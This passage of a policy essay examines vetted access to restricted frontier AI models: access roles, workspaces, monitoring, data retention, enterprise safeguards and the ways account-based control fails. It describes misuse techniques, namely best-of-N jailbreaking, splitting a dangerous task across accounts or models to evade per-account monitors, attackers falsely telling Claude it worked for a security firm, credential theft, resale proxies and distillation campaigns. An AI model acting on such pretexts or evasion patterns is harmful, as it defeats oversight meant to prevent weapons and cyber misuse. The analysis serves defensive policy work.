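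Removing someone from a group may not end their access to the model, because OpenAI gives a user with two roles access if either role allows it. Suppose a technician leaves the virology project and the administrator removes them from the Rosalind group. They still have access if they also belong to a computing group whose role has the model turned on. OpenAI advises administrators to check every role a person holds, and this is a good reason for institutions to review the list of users regularly.

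Restricted work should also have its own workspace, a part of the account with its own members and settings. Anthropic doesn't let administrators assign cyber access to the default workspace in its developer console, presumably because ordinary work tends to end up there. API keys must be disabled in workspaces for the two upper tiers.

A separate workspace makes records easier to review, since everything in it should belong to an approved project. It also helps keep the institution's other work confidential, because Anthropic sets data retention by workspace. A drug company can let Anthropic keep records of its scientists' restricted work while its other workspaces remain under zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic doesn't store their prompts and answers.

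### What monitoring can detect

Unusual volume and unusual hours are the easiest warning signs to notice. If an account that normally sends 50 requests a day sends 5,000 one night, someone may have stolen it. A developer can see this without reading any text. OpenAI classes usage statistics as system data, separate from customers' content, so it can probably monitor volume even for customers with zero data retention. But these signs have become less useful as more scientists leave AI agents running overnight, because an agent doing legitimate work can send thousands of requests at 3 a.m.

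To notice topics outside the approved project, a reviewer needs the text of the requests and a specific application to compare them with. This comparison works well against an employee who was approved to study influenza and starts asking about nerve agents, but badly against someone whose dangerous questions resemble the approved work, such as a vaccine scientist who asks how a virus escapes immunity.

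Several people may also be sharing one account. The signs include simultaneous sessions in different cities and more typing than one person could do. Sharing is harder to detect through an API, where all of an institution's requests may come from the same software. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a partial solution, a "safety_identifier" that the customer's software attaches to each request to show which user it came from. The customer chooses the identifier, though, so a careless programmer could give every user the same one.

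A developer can detect some misuse only by comparing many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes a subtler case, citing Axios. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect, and either conversation could be innocent on its own.

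### Research that changes direction

Good scientists follow unexpected results, and this produces false alarms. Suppose a company is approved to design influenza antigens, and its scientists notice that one design looks promising against a coronavirus. By the next day they are asking about a virus that wasn't in their application. An automated monitor would flag them just as it would flag an employee who had started a dangerous private project.

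Monitoring could produce many false alarms. In the earlier illustration, approved institutions had about 190,000 users, two of whom were malicious. If monitoring wrongly flags one user in 1,000 each week, it produces about 190 false alarms a week, or nearly 10,000 a year. Three full-time reviewers could handle these at half an hour each, which a large developer could afford. A bigger problem is that reviewers would clear thousands of innocent people for every malicious one, and might stop expecting to find anything.

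University biosafety committees already deal with changing projects. Under UNT Dallas' *IBC Project Registration*, a form from one Texas university's committee, scientists can change staff, space or equipment through an amendment, but they must register again if they change their methods or biological agents, and they need a full new review after three years. OpenAI requires biology customers to report "material changes" but doesn't define the term. A similar division would help. Adding a technician could require a short notice, while switching to a new virus would require fresh approval. The developer could then update the project description that its monitoring uses, so that legitimate questions about the changed project don't repeatedly trigger alerts.

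Renewal catches changes that nobody reported. Anthropic reportedly renews its life-science grants every six or twelve months, while OpenAI's biology terms set no renewal date. Renewal is of little use if the institution only signs the same form again. The reviewer should ask for a current list of users, compare it with the employee list, and ask what the team has done with the model since the last review.

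### Contract duties and sanctions

OpenAI's terms for its lowest vetted biology tier show most clearly what an institution must do for a developer after approval. The table separates what each term can prevent from what it does after something has gone wrong.

| Term | What it can prevent | What it does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The customer reports material changes to its application | Unreviewed projects, if the customer is honest | Makes silence a material breach of contract |
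| The customer reports suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours | Further use of a stolen account | Shows who failed to report |
| OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund | Carelessness by institutions that depend on the model | Stops further use, but can't take back answers |
| The customer covers third-party claims over misused credentials | Underspending on security | Moves the cost of lawsuits to the customer |

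Suspension is probably the strongest deterrent, because OpenAI can impose it immediately and without going to court. A company that has built its research around the model has a strong reason to avoid losing access. But suspension doesn't deter a front company that needs only a few good answers and expects to abandon the account.

The 24-hour rule is useful because it covers suspicions, so a security team can't wait until it has finished investigating to report. But it helps only once someone at the institution suspects something. The suspension clause also discourages reporting, because an institution that reports a suspicious employee risks losing access for all its scientists, while one that stays silent may never be found out. OpenAI could reduce this problem by promising that, after a prompt report, it would normally suspend only the affected user.

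The indemnity for third-party claims mostly assigns blame. The prospect of paying may persuade a university's lawyers to support better security. But a small biotech company could not pay for the harm from an epidemic, and a malicious employee is unlikely to care about the employer's legal costs. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to such a clause.

OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version online, and a customer accepts the new version by continuing to use the program. The person who oversees access therefore has to keep checking the page for changes.

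Developers can also impose milder sanctions. OpenAI lists warnings and limits on access among its general enforcement measures, and considers how severe a violation was and whether the user had broken the rules before. Anthropic can narrow a customer's access as well as withdraw it. When a case is ambiguous, pausing one account while someone calls the institution seems better than ignoring the flag or cutting off a whole laboratory's access.

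### Why developers want records and drug companies don't

A drug company's prompts may contain unpublished compounds, trial results and information about patients. The company may have promised regulators or partners to control who sees this material, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. Many such companies therefore want zero data retention. A developer that deletes everything immediately can still check each request as it arrives, but can't compare it with earlier requests.

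On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers from its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable versions, for 30 days on every platform. By default, none of its staff can read them. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic then deletes the data at the end of that period unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

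According to Channel Insider, Anthropic conceded in a risk report that the thirty-day retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Thirty days is also fairly short for finding a patient attacker. If someone spreads a project evenly over six months, the retained records cover only about a sixth of it at any time, unless an early request raises a flag.

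Anthropic has since made exceptions. According to its *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention on Fable for their own internal applications, but may withdraw it in response to misuse. It also lets eligible cybersecurity customers who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. These cybersecurity customers are still subject to real-time classifiers, but they have fewer blocks than the public and, for now, no stored record that would reveal an attack spread over several days. Anthropic intends this surprising combination to be temporary.

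### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's long-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it announced in September 2026. EFS entered public beta on November 24, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026).

The customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of these prompts and answers for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials. They flag any signs they find to the customer, whose staff investigate. Customer storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are each optional. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, though the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

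Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues for this design, which the company says more than 100 customers helped develop. Many of them understood why Anthropic wanted records but found it hard to use a model that kept them. Strict rules govern who may see material such as drug-safety reports and legally privileged documents, and customers' own reviewers already have the training and clearance to read it. Many businesses also monitor employees for insider risk and wanted help extending that monitoring to AI agents.

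Large banks were particularly influential. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a financial security group worked with Anthropic for months on questions such as "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

Competition may also have mattered. Two weeks before the announcement, OpenAI previewed a rival system called Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic must already have been working on EFS by then, but it had an obvious reason to avoid being the only one of the two that required customers to hand over their records.

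### Can a customer review itself?

A large bank can mostly be trusted to review its own use of the model. Misuse would most likely come from a thief or a single dishonest employee, and the bank would be a victim in both cases. Its security team would want to catch the person and could ask the employee's manager what the work was, while Anthropic's reviewers would have to guess. If the bank refused to let outsiders read its data, there might be no review across requests unless the bank did it.

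Self-review fails at a front company, which would ignore flags about its own misuse. It is also weak at a small company where the person who reads the flags may be the one who caused them. Even an honest customer may lack the knowledge to judge some flags. Its security team can recognize a stolen login but may have nobody who can judge whether a question about a toxin is dangerous.

An honest customer may also prefer not to know about misuse, since confirming it could mean losing access. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify how quickly a customer must review a flag or whether it must report what it finds. It also doesn't explain how the system would detect one attacker using accounts at several institutions that keep separate records.

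OpenAI's design deals better with a dishonest customer. As described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. If a small biotech company causes five severe alerts in a week, for example, OpenAI can suspend it. The customer can then appeal or share the relevant text to show that its work was legitimate. OpenAI will sometimes suspend honest customers because it has to act without seeing what they wrote.

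For severe risks, OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for certain models, after which its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. It gives the customer written notice first, which is fair but also warns a dishonest institution.

Anthropic could require customers to report the outcome of the most serious flags while keeping most of the privacy of EFS. For small or new institutions, an independent specialist bound by confidentiality could do the review. Anthropic could also test each customer by having a trusted person there trigger a flag, then seeing whether anyone responds.

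### GPT-Rosalind at Washington University

At Washington University in St. Louis, its technology office, WashU IT, handles much of the everyday supervision. OpenAI provided GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated beta workspace, and WashU IT gives researchers access to it. These researchers also receive instructions for signing in and choosing the model, and guidance on responsible use.

The university's rules for ChatGPT Edu, its general AI service, suggest how such an office works, although the Rosalind workspace may have stricter ones. Users must accept an appropriate use agreement to get an account, and sign a further agreement to use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They log in with their university credentials and lose access when they graduate or their employment ends. This deals well with people who leave, but does less about a researcher who stays at the university and moves to a project that no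 longer needs the model.

WashU IT also tells users that it doesn't normally read their chats but may need to during an investigation or lawsuit. The service keeps chat history for 18 months, so investigators would have far more to work with than 30 days of records, but they would look at it only after someone had become suspicious. Academics would reasonably object if the technology office read their conversations every week. The office could still supervise usefully without reading chats, by checking who has access, whether each person still needs it and whether anyone's use has suddenly increased.

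Some laboratories now supervise themselves more directly. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced an academic plan in October 2026 under which the principal investigator or lab lead manages access. The lead understands the science much better than a technology office does and would probably notice a strange request from a student. But the lead also wants the results, and nobody in the lab is well placed to question the lead's decisions. OpenAI could send a copy of each approval to the university's biosafety officer, so that at least one person outside the lab knows the lab has the model.

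## How access control based on accounts fails

Reviewers vet an institution, but the developer gives access to an account, and any harm comes from the person using it. When a request arrives from an approved hospital's account, the developer knows only that the sender has a valid credential. The sender might be the pharmacologist on the hospital's list, a colleague who borrowed the login, a contractor who maintains the hospital's computers, a thief, or a stranger who paid for access. Even if reviewers vetted the hospital properly, they can't tell which of these people is using the account months later.

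### Stolen and shared credentials

Someone who steals a credential gets the access that its owner was vetted for. The model answers the thief as it would answer the owner, with the same blocks removed.

People already use stolen access to ordinary accounts to misuse AI. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One case involved a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) with stolen API keys, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

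Apart from one case of copying, none of the misuse in that report involved Fable or Mythos models. This is only weak evidence in favor of vetting, because Anthropic could report only what it caught, it selected the most notable cases, and few organizations had Mythos for most of that period. A stolen Mythos credential would also be worth more than an ordinary one, so thieves will probably try harder to get one as the programs grow.

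People who work at AI companies can lose control of their accounts too. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) mentions a recent "ethical hack" of OpenAI that exposed several employees' ChatGPT accounts. A vaccine company of 40 people would probably not protect its accounts any better.

The login and key rules that Anthropic sets for its cyber tiers are the best defense against account theft. They do little to prevent sharing, because a scientist can hand a colleague the security key along with the laptop. People mostly share logins for mundane reasons, such as a new postdoc having to wait three weeks for access. An institution that can add an approved user in a day removes most of the temptation, and monitoring can then flag the remaining sharing as suspicious.

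### Insiders at honest institutions

Login rules don't stop people with authorized access from abusing it. Yildirim also describes the case of a former OpenAI engineer. Authorities accuse the engineer of hiding a recording device in a restricted conference room, allegedly while in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng. The accusation concerns trade secrets rather than misuse of a model. But if it is true, a company with plenty of money and strong reasons to screen its staff still hired someone who spied on it.

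Besides capping the number of users, a developer could apply the two-person rule that militaries use for nuclear weapons to the most dangerous requests. The model would hold its answer until a second approved user at the institution had read and approved the request. A lone insider would have to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague who knows the science. The rule would be impractical for everyday work, since scientists would often be waiting for each other and would soon start approving requests without reading them. It seems reasonable for a project with three named scientists and a few sensitive questions a week.

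### Contractors and suppliers

Outside companies often have access to a model that nobody has recognized as access. Staff at a supplier that tests the model, labels its output or manages its users' accounts can end up with permissions that a customer would have to apply for.

The clearest case involves Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos that Anthropic gave to a small group of partners in April 2026. The partners included Apple and Goldman Sachs, according to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026). Within days, an unapproved group was also using the model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* describes the group as a private online community that looks for unreleased models and tries them out.

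Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with a guess about where the model was, so it didn't need to attack Anthropic's own systems. It based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. One supplier's leak therefore made another supplier's access more useful. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

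Luckily, the group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. It had used the model continuously since the release and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story, so either Anthropic had not noticed or it had not yet managed to shut the group out.

Better vetting of Apple or Goldman Sachs would have made no difference, because the weak point was on the developer's side. A developer should hold its suppliers to the rules it sets for customers in the same tier: named users, a cap on their number, company devices and an end date. It should also keep restricted models out of any environment that a supplier uses for other work. eSecurity Planet similarly concludes that early-access programs add exposure when companies don't consistently enforce controls, monitoring and isolation. Approved institutions have the same problem with their own suppliers, since a hospital may pay an outside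 firm to administer its accounts. A reviewer can ask who has administrator rights and who employs them.

### Resale to people nobody checked

Some account holders sell access. Anthropic reported on this trade in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can also distill them without permission.

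According to Anthropic, Chinese AI companies got around its ban on customers in China by buying access from proxy services, which pass their customers' requests through large numbers of accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, the service replaces it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Anthropic's models with requests from unrelated customers, which made the copying harder to detect.

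To the developer, everyone who uses a reseller's account looks like the account holder. The reseller can presumably also read what its customers send. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists "harvested user exchanges" among the methods that Anthropic described in September, alongside proxy networks and fake accounts. A scientist who buys cheap access from a reseller may be giving away unpublished work.

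These services sold ordinary access, and there is no public evidence of anyone reselling a vetted account. An established drug company would risk too much by reselling its access, but for a front company, renting it out might be the most profitable option. OpenAI's internal-use rule and Anthropic's requirement for separate approval of client work both forbid this, but a contract won't deter a company set up to deceive the developer.

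A developer could find some resellers by buying access from them, sending a distinctive but harmless request, and checking which account it came through. This is cheap, and it produces evidence about a particular account, not just a suspicion based on traffic. The developer could also reduce demand for resellers by selling lawful access more widely, since some of their customers are probably ordinary people in countries it doesn't serve.

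### Many accounts under one controller

The copying campaigns are also the best evidence of how many accounts one organization can control. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million.

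Later disclosures were larger. Anthropic attributed another campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab Qwen in a letter dated June 10, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. By September, Anthropic was reporting much higher traffic from Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

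| Anthropic's disclosure | Attributed to | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Not given | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | More than 3,500 | Over 151 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together. It is unclear why the September count of accounts is so much lower.

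Limits on single accounts fail because the average use per account can look ordinary. In the campaign Anthropic described in June, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day. Many honest programmers use Claude more than that. The traffic in the September disclosure peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If 3,500 accounts produced it, each averaged about 850 that day, which is high for a person but normal for a company's software.

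Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Moonshot spread its traffic over hundreds of accounts of different types, which made it harder to recognize as one operation, but request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

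Nearly all of this concerned models that anyone can sign up for, so it doesn't show that vetting failed. Vetting should work well against this kind of attack, because reviewers would notice if someone invented 25,000 institutions, each with a registration number, a person with a passport and a plausible research plan. But Anthropic said that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited educational accounts, security research programs and startup organizations. Developers want to be generous to these applicants and may accept weaker evidence from them. Anthropic has tightened verification for all three.

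Its newer defenses seem to work too. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, Anthropic cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut from 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the February disclosure, and a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million.

Developers would find it harder to catch someone building a weapon than a company copying a model. Copying a model takes millions of answers, which form a pattern. A terrorist might need only 40, and could get them through five false institutions, few enough that all of them could plausibly pass vetting.

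### A task divided among accounts

A person who controls several accounts can also split a dangerous project among them. Suppose a monitor flags any account that asks ten closely related questions in a sensitive area. It would catch a project that needs 40 such questions if one account asked them all, but not if five accounts asked eight each. Any rule that counts activity separately for each account has this weakness, as the bank reporting threshold did.

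Splitting a task can work even without extra accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 organizations (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic said the hackers had broken the attacks into small tasks that looked innocent and had told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm. False claims like this are why developers ask for proof that a security firm exists.

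Attackers can also divide the work between models from different companies. According to Yildirim, a Chinese-speaking hacker recently used agents powered by both DeepSeek and Claude Code to break into more than 100 business websites, out of more than 1,200 that the campaign targeted. The hacker may have combined the two for convenience rather than to avoid detection. Either way, Anthropic could see at most the work that went through Claude. If the hacker ran DeepSeek's open-weight model privately, nobody else could see the rest.

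The remedy is for developers to judge groups of accounts together, using the same signals that exposed the copying campaigns, and to share what they find with each other. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of copying with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. Developers could do the same for dangerous biology, describing suspicious patterns without sharing any customer's prompts. It would still be hard to tell which accounts are working together. Two vaccine companies that study the same virus will ask similar questions in the same month, particularly during an outbreak, and a system that links accounts by topic would wrongly flag them as coordinating. Shared payment details or devices are much better grounds for suspicion than shared subject matter.

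Zero data retention makes the comparison harder still, and so do systems like EFS when each institution keeps its own logs.

### Customer records as a target

Vetting also creates records that attackers could steal. A developer's files may show which institutions have access to restricted capabilities, who their administrators are, what they are working on and which security controls they have. This information would be useful to an attacker who wanted a Mythos login.

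An intrusion in October 2026 showed that this danger is realistic. Cathedral, a security startup whose founders had worked at the US Department of Government Efficiency, aimed AI agents at Anthropic under a program that invites outsiders to look for vulnerabilities. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents took less than 12 hours to find paths to sensitive information through third-party sales, HR and IT software. They reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

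The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of systems, which held business contact information for customers and partners and some basic user account records. It said the researchers did not reach Claude conversations, source code or model weights. It also said they had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into its software directly. According to Chowdhary, Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of breaking the program's rules by not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with good research practice.

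Cathedral sells security and Anthropic's business depends on trust, so each has an interest in its own version. Even in Anthropic's version, outsiders reached customer contacts and account records. Neither Yildirim nor Chowdhary reports whether these included customers of the trusted access programs. A list of business contacts would still help someone write a convincing fake email to an administrator.

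Developers can reduce this risk fairly cheaply by keeping vetting files out of the sales database, letting only the reviewers open them, and deleting supporting documents once someone has made a decision. For most purposes, a developer needs only a record that a laboratory's biosafety certificate was valid until a certain date, not the certificate itself. Deleting documents conflicts somewhat with the case for outside audits of approvals, since an auditor has to see what the reviewer saw. Keeping full files for a random sample of applications would probably be enough for audits.

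### Models that need no account

An attacker can also avoid accounts altogether by downloading an open-weight model instead of seeking access to the restricted one. The best open-weight models trail the best closed models by months rather than years. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so if the gap is six months, open-weight models would match its general ability around the end of that year. They might still be worse at dangerous biology, especially if their developers leave relevant data out of training. But nobody can monitor or withdraw a downloaded model, and a user with modest technical skill can train it to stop refusing.

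Failures of account control may also shorten the gap. Anthropic argues that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards. Anthropic competes with these labs and wants stricter export controls, so it has reasons to emphasize the copying. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats the size of the benefit as an open question, and notes that prominent early research on reasoning models relied on Google's Gemini. The benefit probably differs between companies. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, which seems too few to explain much of its progress, while MiniMax's 13 million could have made a real difference.

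In biology, much of the relevant software was never behind an account. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classed 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. It also found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards, which is less worrying because many such tools do nothing dangerous and don't need them.

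General models still matter because many of these tools are difficult to install and run, and their output means little to someone without training. A general model can help with both problems, so a less skilled attacker might need one to get much out of a free design tool. Vetting can restrict access to the best general models. It does much less against the well-resourced experts whom Moulange and colleagues worried about most, since those experts can already run the tools themselves.

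### Whether buying time is worth the cost

These facts support the serious objection that vetting only buys time. Honest scientists submit passports, wait for decisions and sometimes get refused, and a few months later anyone can download a similar model. On this view, these burdens recur with every model even though the protection is always temporary.

The usual reply is that delay is useful if defenders use the time. This argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where a software company that gets a powerful model six months before criminals do can find and patch many of the flaws the criminals would have found. Those flaws stay fixed for everyone who installs the patch. If each new model goes to vetted defenders first, they also always have better tools than the public, even though the advantage from any one model is temporary.

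The reply depends on defenders getting access quickly. The two months that organizations reportedly spent lobbying for Mythos would use up a third of a six-month lead before any work began. Hospitals and utilities that lack the staff to use the model would not benefit from the remaining four months either. Slow vetting therefore harms security as well as business, and developers should consider this when they decide how many documents to demand.

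Delay helps less in biology because defenses there take longer to put in place. Six months is short for developing a vaccine, and even the new American rules on DNA suppliers don't take full effect until October 2027. But a single failure could do the most harm in biology, so each month without an attack is worth a great deal, and the delay may be worth having even if defenders make little use of it. It would be worth far more if governments aimed to improve the physical controls before it ended.

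### Where better vetting helps

Vetting works best against attackers who have to apply for access as an institution, and it becomes less effective the less directly an attacker is involved in the application. The ratings in this table are judgments rather than measurements.

| Failure | How much better vetting can help | Stronger controls |
|---|---|---|
| Many false accounts | A lot, because each false institution is expensive to create | Linking accounts by payment, device and timing |
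| Resale | Somewhat, by rejecting front companies | Test purchases from resellers |
| Suppliers with inherited access | Somewhat, if the developer vets suppliers as it vets customers | Isolated systems and separate permissions |
| Insiders | A little, through fewer and better-known users | Release by a second person; attentive colleagues |
| Stolen or shared credentials | A little, by demanding good logins | Credentials tied to a device; monitoring |
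| Divided tasks | Very little | Comparison across accounts and developers |
| Open-weight models and downloadable tools | None | DNA synthesis screening; faster patching; limits on dangerous training data |

DNA synthesis screening deserves particular attention because it doesn't depend on how the attacker got the design. A supplier that checks orders for dangerous sequences can stop a thief with a stolen login, a malicious employee, or someone with a downloaded model. Screening also happens at a late and expensive stage, when the attacker has to give an address and wait for a package.

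Screening DNA orders also has weaknesses. Suppliers did poorly in the MIT test, novel designs are hard to recognize, and an attacker who grows a natural pathogen from a sample needs no synthetic DNA. Still, a government would probably do better to spend an extra hour testing DNA suppliers than reading another university's application for access, because every attacker who needs made-to-order DNA has to get it from somewhere.

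Cybersecurity has no similar physical step, because an exploit is only text and can do damage within minutes. The nearest equivalent is patching, which also works regardless of which model found the flaw. A developer misplaces its effort if it vets security firms carefully but leaves volunteer maintainers with thousands of unfixed bug reports.
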